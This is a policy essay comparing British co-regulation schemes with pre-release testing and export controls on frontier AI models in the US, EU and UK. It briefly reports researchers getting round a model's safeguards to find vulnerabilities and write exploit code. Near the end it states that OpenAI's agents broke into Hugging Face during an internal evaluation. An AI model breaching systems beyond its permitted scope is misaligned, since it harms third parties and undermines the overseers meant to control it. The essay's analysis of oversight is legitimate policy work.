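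Some firms had not completed their applications by the deadline. The Treasury created a temporary status that let them keep trading under the FSA's rules and penalties, as Osborne Clarke's *new interim status for johnny come lately insurers* explains. Without it, the law could have shut out firms that were willing to comply but were late with their paperwork.

### The newspapers and section 40

In the press, unlike in pesticides, the companies outside the system included the largest ones. From 1991 the publisher-funded Press Complaints Commission dealt with complaints against newspapers that agreed to take part. In January 2011 the owner of the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star* fell outside the system after it stopped paying towards the cost. Its newspapers continued to publish as usual.

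Later that year, the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The government set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson. In November 2012 he recommended that the industry create a new, more independent regulator, and that a separate body check whether it met proper standards. He wanted legal incentives for publishers to join but did not propose compulsory membership. A law that forbade unlicensed newspapers would have given the state a dangerous power over what people could publish.

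A Royal Charter, a formal document issued in the monarch's name, set up the Press Recognition Panel to check whether press regulators met its criteria. To be recognised, a regulator had to be independent of publishers and politicians, be able to impose fines of up to £1 million, and offer cheap arbitration to people with legal claims against newspapers.

Most large publishers refused to join a recognised regulator. They set up their own, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which has never applied for recognition. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed out of both systems and handled complaints themselves. The Press Recognition Panel recognised a different regulator, Impress, in October 2016, but its members were mostly small local and online publishers.

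The publishers' main objection was that politicians could change the Charter with a two-thirds vote in each House of Parliament. They also distrusted Impress because most of its money came from a charity linked to the family of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. Both objections helped the publishers present their refusal as a defence of press freedom. They had commercial reasons too, since a stricter regulator could fine them and make it cheaper to bring claims against them.

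Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was supposed to make refusal expensive. In English courts, the loser of a case normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. In libel, privacy and similar cases, section 40 would usually have made a publisher outside a recognised regulator pay the claimant's costs even if the publisher won, while members of a regulator would usually have been protected from paying the claimant's costs even if they lost. Courts could have made exceptions, for example if the regulator's arbitration could not have settled the dispute.

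Suppose a businessman brought a weak libel claim against a local newspaper, and each side spent £100,000 on lawyers. If the newspaper won, it could normally recover most of its costs, but under section 40 it might have had to pay the full £200,000. Supporters argued that a newspaper that denied people cheap arbitration should bear the cost of going to court, while opponents argued that rich people could use the threat of costs to suppress accurate reporting.

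Section 40 could take effect only if a minister made an order, and no minister made one. After a public consultation, the government said in March 2018 that it would repeal the section, and the Media Act 2024 did so. Nobody can know whether the penalty would have worked. But publishers had a good alternative to joining. They could persuade ministers not to bring the section into force, and they had far more political influence than a pesticide importer.

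A milder penalty did take effect in November 2015. Courts could now award extra damages against publishers outside a recognised regulator for especially outrageous conduct. The large publishers stayed out anyway, perhaps because they thought courts would rarely award such damages.

### Four ways to deal with outsiders

| Method | Main examples | What it needs | How outsiders can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
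| Exclusion by members | Pesticides before 1983; GISC's Rule F42 | Members who control nearly all supply, and protection from competition law | Complain to a competition authority |
| Penalties for staying out | Section 40 | A penalty that is certain to take effect, and a scheme that companies can accept | Persuade ministers not to use it |
| Control through intermediaries | Premium-rate calls | A service that every seller needs, run by companies the regulator can punish | Find another way to reach or charge customers |
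| Legal ban on unapproved sale | Pesticides from 1986; videos; insurance sales from 2005 | A clear definition, prompt approvals and enough enforcement | Sell illegally, or operate from abroad |

Exclusion is most effective, and most likely to break competition law, when members control something that outsiders cannot do without. A boycott by a few small insurers would have worried nobody, but few brokers would have joined GISC because of it. The Takeover Panel relied on exclusion for decades, but City firms had much firmer official support than GISC did because the government had built its own rules around the Panel's code.

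A phone network that cut off a dishonest seller was also refusing to do business with it, but the network was obeying a code with legal force and did not need an agreement with its competitors. A regulator can therefore use intermediaries such as phone networks to control other companies without letting the intermediaries decide who may trade.

Penalties for staying out suit industries such as newspapers, where a ban would do too much harm. Some companies may rationally choose to pay them. The penalty has to be large enough to matter, but a very large one may provoke the same objections as a ban. Parliament tried to avoid this problem with section 40 by leaving the final decision to ministers, which gave publishers a reason to wait and lobby.

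A legal ban is the best way to deal with companies that would never join voluntarily, if the law can reach them. Someone still has to enforce it, as the trade in unrated videos showed. A ban can also be unfair to companies whose products are safe. The rapid clearance scheme for identical pesticides and the temporary status for insurance sellers gave such companies a way to comply. Without something similar, a ban could protect established companies from competition, much as the pesticide makers' boycott did.

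## What has happened where AI developers already face compulsion?

Leading developers kept giving models to American testers after June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Anthropic promised the testers more access than before. This cooperation is hard to attribute to goodwill, because every developer had by then seen that the government could force a model's withdrawal. The European Union has a statute for the same purpose, but the European Commission could not enforce the relevant parts until 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond to it.

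### The agreements with CAISI

The closest American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It also relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

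Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI does for AISI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government may take part. This probably makes the tests more useful for national security, but it also means that a company is showing its model to officials who may have other dealings with the company. The Commerce Department, for example, runs CAISI and also controls exports.

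Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of models before release. Like the drug companies of 1963, the three developers signed when a legal requirement was a real possibility. That possibility may not be why they signed, since such agreements presumably take more than a day to negotiate.

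### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which is mostly about cybersecurity. It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, along these lines:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber abilities. A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
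2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. A developer that followed the framework could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling its model to the public. Because the threshold depends on cyber abilities, the framework might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

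The order promised to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. It also said that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute to authorise it, and the order cites none for this purpose.

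### How Anthropic lost two models for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. (It had announced an earlier Mythos model in April.) Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

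At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

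The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new.

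A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls, and that the episode had created a lack of trust (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be true, because a company can handle a minor flaw badly. But Anthropic's is easier to check, since the company named the models it tested.

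Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

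Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

Testing before release gave Anthropic little protection. The government took part in the tests, but three days after launch it acted against the model because of someone else's finding. Under the Medicines Act, a company facing the refusal of a drug licence could expect a warning, a hearing and written reasons, whereas Anthropic says it at first received only verbal evidence of the problem.

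### What Anthropic offered afterwards

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Testers would also get access to the safeguards, so they could look for weaknesses before a broad release. The company offered them a large allocation of computing power and staff to work alongside them. It also said it would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.

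The government came out of the dispute with a promise of more information than it had before, which is some evidence against the fear that compulsion makes companies share less. But Anthropic had been working with federal testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. It also made the offer when it badly needed good relations with the government. It is unclear whether Anthropic will volunteer awkward details that nobody asks for, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

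In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It thought the directive met none of these conditions. Later it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The legal basis for the directive was doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

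A more basic problem was whether Anthropic had exported anything. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who question Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its parameters or code. In 2016 the export regulator said that potential access to a technology alone did not count as an export.

The government could reply that foreign companies copy models by distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to an enormous number of questions. The essay is sceptical of this reply because the rules already accept a similar risk with ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the rules on foreigners inside the United States do not cover the finished program.

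A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never need to answer the question. Anthropic complied on the first evening despite its objections. Even a strong legal case might not have helped it much, because its customers would have had no access during the litigation. Delay caused much the same problem for bidders who took the Takeover Panel to court.

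### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

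OpenAI agreed to the request and gave the model to around 20 companies on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. It said it agreed because that seemed the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

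CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

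OpenAI's talks resembled the voluntary drug committee's informal dealings with companies in that they were quick and the people who understood the product were available. However, cabinet members took part, and OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a release. The White House disputed this, with an official saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

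### A framework that only some companies can read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The June order had classified the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the government would not share something widely merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing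 to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

There may be good reasons to hide the exact tests, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, but they don't justify keeping a company from knowing what it is agreeing to. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that developers who had not been briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. The British voluntary schemes had trouble with companies that knew the rules and chose to stay out, whereas some companies may be outside the American framework because nobody has told them the rules.

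The framework excludes open models by design, though these are the models for which testing before release matters most. People briefed on the framework said that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art" (another Axios *Scoop* (2026)).

That may partly reflect the limits of the government's legal powers. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a directive like the one given to Anthropic might not work against a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models, and the US government would struggle to make them wait 30 days.

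### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the framework as a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October in Lawfare, a legal publication, Conner (2026) said that the framework's secrecy had left it unclear which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to Britain because the White House had recently asked developers to hold models back from AISI.

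Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though he accepts that no single step created a licensing system. He also worries that if the rules are secret, an administration could hold up one company's model and approve a rival's without outsiders being able to detect the favouritism. He points to the government's existing feud with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has been trying to designate a "supply chain risk".

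Conner's employer is on the left and regularly criticizes the administration, but a think tank on the right has made the argument too. On the day OpenAI began its limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing system in practice.

"Licensing" seems slightly too strong to me, because a developer can still lawfully launch a model in the United States without asking anybody for permission. The government also lifted its controls within three weeks and delayed GPT-5.6 by only about two weeks. But in some respects a licence like the one for drugs would be better for developers, because they would know what evidence to send and could contest a refusal.

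The American arrangement is closer to a voluntary scheme with an undefined backstop power. On-demand television companies knew that Ofcom could fine them for breaking the content rules. The export controls, by contrast, had no stated connection to the testing scheme, and nobody has said whether a company that declined a test would face them.

Bidders probably tolerated the Takeover Panel's informal power because its code was public and a company in doubt could get a ruling within days.

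Every company at the August meeting agreed to the framework, so there is no public example of what happens to a developer that refuses. Their agreement therefore reveals little about how much they would cooperate if the government had no other power over them. Since the June episode, researchers who find a way round a model's safeguards know that reporting it could take the model off the market. Some may report less, particularly if they work for a company that sells the model or depends on it.

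### What the European Union can demand

The EU set out its powers first, in the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Developers that put one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, though some open models are exempt from some of these duties.

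The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, including open ones, must tell the Commission about them, test them for dangers, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

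- It can demand documents and information, and may hold talks with the developer first.
- It can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- It can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
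- It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers and refusing access to a model can both lead to a fine.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets, and a company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

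Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model when it chooses, without the Commission's approval, and the AI Office may begin an evaluation only afterwards. The EU has much clearer legal powers than the United States, but the US government has had more influence over when models are released.

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the digital omnibus. The main delay it proposed was to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment. It did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

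### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what developers must achieve but gives little detail about how. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

This is co-regulation in the sense that a voluntary code has legal powers behind it. Unlike most of the British examples, it has no industry body like ATVOD between the companies and the regulator. The AI Office organised the drafting and checks whether companies keep to the code.

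The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They should set out in advance how they will judge and limit risks, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and normally use outside evaluators. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which can be as short as two days when a model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

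OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the part closest to the work of AISI and CAISI, and turned down the parts on transparency and copyright. One company's decision proves little, but it suggests that a developer may object less to safety checks than to rules about its training data. A law that bundled the two together could lose some cooperation on the first because of the second.

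Meta has refused the code but is still bound by the Act. Like any developer that has not signed, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission has warned that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, since it will know less about how they work. This penalty for staying out is mild, but it follows from routine compliance checks and needs no ministerial order. Section 40, the costs penalty for newspapers outside a recognised regulator, failed because it required such an order.

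### Why the European record is so thin

As of December 2026, the Commission has held its enforcement powers for only four months. A contested fine would probably take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A request for documents might never become public if the company answered it.

The list of signatories is not strong evidence of cooperation either. Companies signed a year before they could be fined, when the promise was easy to make, and they knew the law would apply whether or not they signed. A better test will come when the AI Office asks for something a developer would rather not give, such as a version of a model without its safeguards. The Act's wording on access seems broad enough to allow that request, but a company could dispute this.

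Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to models but the EU cybersecurity agency cannot, so the agency's long wait for Mythos 5 is not a fair test of the Act. A more awkward legal problem is that the Act's duties depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market, and a model that goes only to selected American organisations may never reach it. The Commission could then have trouble demanding access to a model that was kept off the European market because its developer thought it too dangerous.

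## What do these cases predict for compulsory testing of AI models?

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked AI developers to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to the models. The British cases suggest that most developers would accept the duty if the tests stayed quick. The cases are much less useful for predicting what would happen if a foreign government told a developer to refuse.

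### The argument between the MI6 chief and the business secretary

Metreweli was speaking at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. She wanted independent evaluation to become an established part of developing advanced AI, and compared it with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Open-weight models particularly worried her because "released models cannot be recalled", as Lin (2026) quoted her in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. She also showed how small AISI is by putting its budget at 0.004% of worldwide spending on AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

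Reynolds thought no single country could pass such a law on its own. He also feared that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Either loss could happen without the other, since a developer could deny AISI early access to a model and still sell it in Britain, or withdraw a model from Britain after AISI has tested it.

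Reynolds added that removing AI's risks is "not as easy" as passing a law, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers would rather seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before those talks finish.

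The government's position is less settled than Reynolds made it sound. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment's purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article hostile to the amendment, reads it far more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

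If Smith is right, ministers asked in October for something close to the power that Reynolds argued against in December. But the clause seems to cover a developer only if it is a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. That would make it more useful for models already in service than for testing before release.

### Would a law cost Britain access?

Drug companies accepted British licensing even though most of the major manufacturers in Britain were foreign-owned. None of the firms that answered Hartley and Maynard's survey wanted to abolish the Medicines Act.

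Those companies had reasons to stay that AI developers may not share. The National Health Service buys most of the medicines that British patients use, so a company that avoided the regulator gave up a very large customer. Many of the companies had factories and staff in the country. They also had to run much the same tests for regulators elsewhere, especially in the United States. AI developers sell to thousands of British customers, and most developers keep their models on computers abroad. The government could still create a similar but weaker incentive by refusing to buy untested models for its own departments. Companies in the pesticides scheme had a similar incentive, because the official list of effective farm chemicals included only cleared products.

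*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides more direct evidence on AI. It compared when 375 models became available in the United States, the EU and Britain, and found that 7% of releases (about 26) reached Britain late or not at all, against 11% (about 41) for the EU.

This study partly supports Reynolds. Euronews (2026) reported that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, so legal duties do sometimes keep models out of a market. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the best model available, though developers building their own applications could use it immediately.

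But *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that most of the regulatory trouble came from data protection law, which Britain already has. The highest-ranked model at any given time always reached Britain without delay, and delays became less common over the years. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had held back any releases. That last finding deserves little weight, because the study came out in June 2026, before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

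A developer deciding whether to leave Britain would compare its British revenue with the cost of a test. For the companies that AISI already tests, the extra cost is small. They might worry more about the precedent, since 20 other governments could then demand their own tests. Even so, staying would usually be more profitable than leaving.

The American government is a bigger problem for a British law than the companies are. The White House's request in September 2026 interrupted AISI's early access even though no British law had provoked it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this kind of control over releases on security grounds as a growing pattern. A British statute would not have dissuaded the White House, or given the companies more reason to fear the British government than the American one.

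Being wrong would have serious consequences, which supports Reynolds's side. Smith cites a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that researchers found in October with OpenAI's tools. A country without the newest models would learn of such flaws later than its attackers.

### Developers that cooperate now would mostly go on cooperating

Of the six predictions that the British cases support, the best supported is that established companies will keep taking part once testing is compulsory. Drug companies kept submitting products after licensing became compulsory, City firms kept obeying the Takeover Panel, and on-demand television companies stayed on the register when Ofcom replaced ATVOD. There is no known example of established companies leaving in these cases, although the 1980 survey of drug makers would have missed any that had quit the country.

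Large companies often stand to gain from compulsion because they already pay for the checks, and a law makes their competitors pay too. Pesticide manufacturers asked for legislation in 1964 because importers were undercutting them. Anthropic has likewise called for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

The prediction depends on the law changing little about the tests. The drug companies met the same experts before and after 1971, and their commercial secrets were better protected afterwards. If Parliament instead gave the testing to people the AI companies had never worked with, and required a 2,500-page form, the drug industry's experience would be a worse guide. The prediction also depends on the US government not interfering.

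A drop in AI launches in the first few months of compulsory testing would be weak evidence of how testing affects launches in the long run. New drug submissions fell sharply when licensing began, probably because companies had rushed to beat the deadline, and AI developers could bring launches forward for the same reason.

The prediction would be wrong, and Reynolds right, if two of the companies now working with AISI kept a leading model out of Britain for more than six months, blamed the testing law, and had received no request from the American government.

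### The law would obtain models and documents, and warnings would still need goodwill

Parliament could require a developer to provide a particular version of a model with its safeguards off, enough computing power to test it, and the company's own test results, but it could not make an engineer mention something odd that nobody had asked about.

The older regulators ran into this limit too, as ATVOD did with BBC Worldwide and the inspectors did at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory. Powers work best when officials know what to ask for, and with frontier AI they often won't.

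A company's goodwill can also give evaluators deeper access than a law is likely to specify. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Lin reports that METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, although Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. A statute could copy these terms, but it would have more trouble making a company's staff willing to explain things.

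The British cases don't show that companies volunteer less once a tester has legal powers, but nobody counted voluntary disclosures. AISI could avoid the same gap by recording now, while testing is voluntary, how many problems developers raise unprompted. A sharp fall after legislation would show that compulsion had made developers less candid. The prediction could also fail in the other direction, if developers regularly used compulsory reports to disclose dangers that the law had not described.

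### Testing would slow down, and exemptions would follow

The drug regulator took roughly twice as long once licensing began, and ministers loosened the rules on trials only after ten years. HSE later relaxed its demands on the safest genetic engineering work too.

Formal rights and a shortage of staff caused much of the delay in drug licensing, and an AI law could create both. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, but under such a law they would have to write evidence for lawyers as well as test models. The Takeover Panel stayed quick largely because it controlled its own procedures.

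In absolute terms the delays would be short. American officials held up GPT-5.6 for 13 days, and doubling that would add less than a fortnight. But OpenAI released that model in July, and by 1 December AISI had published results on two newer ones. In an industry that replaces its products within months, a few extra weeks use up a good part of a model's commercial life. Pressure for exemptions would probably build within two or three years, and they would probably take these forms:

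- no new test for a small update to a model that AISI has already examined, much as importers got quick clearance for pesticides identical to approved ones
- permission by default if the tester raises no objection by a deadline, like the 35-day rule for drug trials
- lighter treatment for developers with a good record

Permission by default is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the model if a late result is bad, but it would be reckless for an open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released. A law that copied the drug trial rule and gave both the same deadline would therefore not suit open-weight models.

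This prediction would be wrong if, three years after the law took effect, a typical test took no longer than it does under voluntary testing and nobody had needed an exemption. That could happen if staffing grew with the workload and the regulator controlled its own procedures.

### The early disputes would be about which models the law covers

ATVOD spent much of its time deciding whether services counted as television, and officials struggled to define genetic manipulation. Companies dispute definitions because a company that falls outside the definition is freed from all its other obligations.

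An AI law could avoid most of ATVOD's difficulty, because there are few enough frontier developers for ministers to name them. The disputes would then be about individual models. For example, developers and regulators might disagree about whether a model is new if the developer has only trained an old one for another month, whether a company has sold a model in Britain when a bank in Leeds uses it through an American cloud service, and whether the law applies to a model that the developer uses only internally. The October amendment already raises a question of this kind, because one energy company's choice of software could make a foreign developer subject to British ministers' powers.

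In AI testing, ruling quickly matters more than getting every ruling right. An appeal as slow as Channel Flip's could outlast the AI model it concerned. An AI regulator would do better to copy the Takeover Panel, which ruled within days.

The comparison with television would be a poor one if no developer contested its coverage by the rules in the first two years, or if companies argued mainly about test results.

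### A ban would catch sellers and miss much of the open-weight trade

Legal bans have worked against British companies that ignored voluntary schemes, including video distributors and pesticide importers. They have worked less well against businesses that could leave, such as pornography sites, which moved abroad and kept their British viewers.

Open-weight developers have even less need of a British presence. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, as Lin reports. One user can account for many downloads, and most were presumably outside Britain. But a company that earns nothing from British downloads could ignore a British regulator without loss.

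The premium-rate regulator controlled foreign sellers through British phone networks. Parliament could similarly forbid cloud companies and software suppliers to offer untested models to British customers. This would cover most ordinary businesses, which would rather rent a model than run one themselves, but it would not stop criminals from running untested models on their own hardware.

AISI would not need permission to test an open-weight model once it was public. The results would come too late to prevent the release, but hospitals and banks could learn from them what to prepare for.

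Two things would count against this prediction. Open-weight developers with no British sales might start submitting models for testing before release because of the law. Alternatively, British businesses might respond to rules on cloud companies by running untested models themselves, which would mean that control through intermediaries had failed even where it looked strongest.

### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

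ControlAI would make AISI a regulator, while the Commons committee's findings suggest keeping enforcement separate. Britain has tried both arrangements, and the record favours separation only when each body answers a different question.

Under the Medicines Act, experts judged the evidence on a drug and ministers issued or refused the licence. The BBFC rated videos, while local officials and the police dealt with people who sold unrated ones. Both divisions of labour lasted for decades. The arrangement between ATVOD and Ofcom worked less well because both decided whether a service fell within the law, and Ofcom eventually took over ATVOD's work.

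AISI and the regulator would probably stay separate if AISI reported what a model could do and the regulator decided what the law required. If the regulator built its own laboratory and repeated AISI's tests, ministers would eventually merge the two to save money. The first prediction would be wrong if ministers merged them to save money within ten years despite a clear division of work.

The officials who fear that AISI will lose its early access assume that developers will be guarded with anyone who can punish them. The genetic engineering case is evidence against this, since some companies preferred the familiar HSE, which could prosecute them, to an advisory group that could not. AI developers are already familiar with AISI but would not be with a new regulator.

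A middle course would be to let AISI demand a model but allow only another body to fine the developer or stop a sale. Developers would then want to know which results AISI passes on. The law could list in advance the findings that AISI must report, such as a model that helps substantially with a biological weapon, and keep the rest confidential. Some findings would still be hard to classify, but developers would have less reason to be as guarded with testers as they would be with a prosecutor.

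### Where the comparison fails

Every prediction about "most companies" is less reliable for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Patients would hardly have noticed if one of 83 drug manufacturers had left Britain, but if one of the three or four leading AI developers left, Britain would lose a large part of what the law was meant to cover. Each developer knows this, so a law on frontier models would partly be a negotiation with individual companies.

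The tests are also immature and go out of date quickly. Testers cannot try everything a model might do, and if they find no dangerous ability, they may only have asked in the wrong way. According to Constantin, the two Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber exercise in five hours. Once a model passes a test completely, the test cannot show how much further its abilities go. If Parliament had made that exercise the statutory standard for approval, the standard would already need replacing.

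Official approval could therefore mislead people. Patients reasonably assume that a licensed drug has passed tests that predict its effects fairly well, and customers might assume the same of an approved model with much less justification.

Drug licences, video ratings and pesticide approvals all take effect at the point of sale, but an AI model can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a law on selling models would not have covered. The 1978 rules on genetic manipulation are a closer match, since they covered the laboratory work and made inspection a condition of the riskier experiments. But those laboratories were in Britain, where HSE inspectors could visit them, and HSE could not make unannounced visits to a data centre in Texas.

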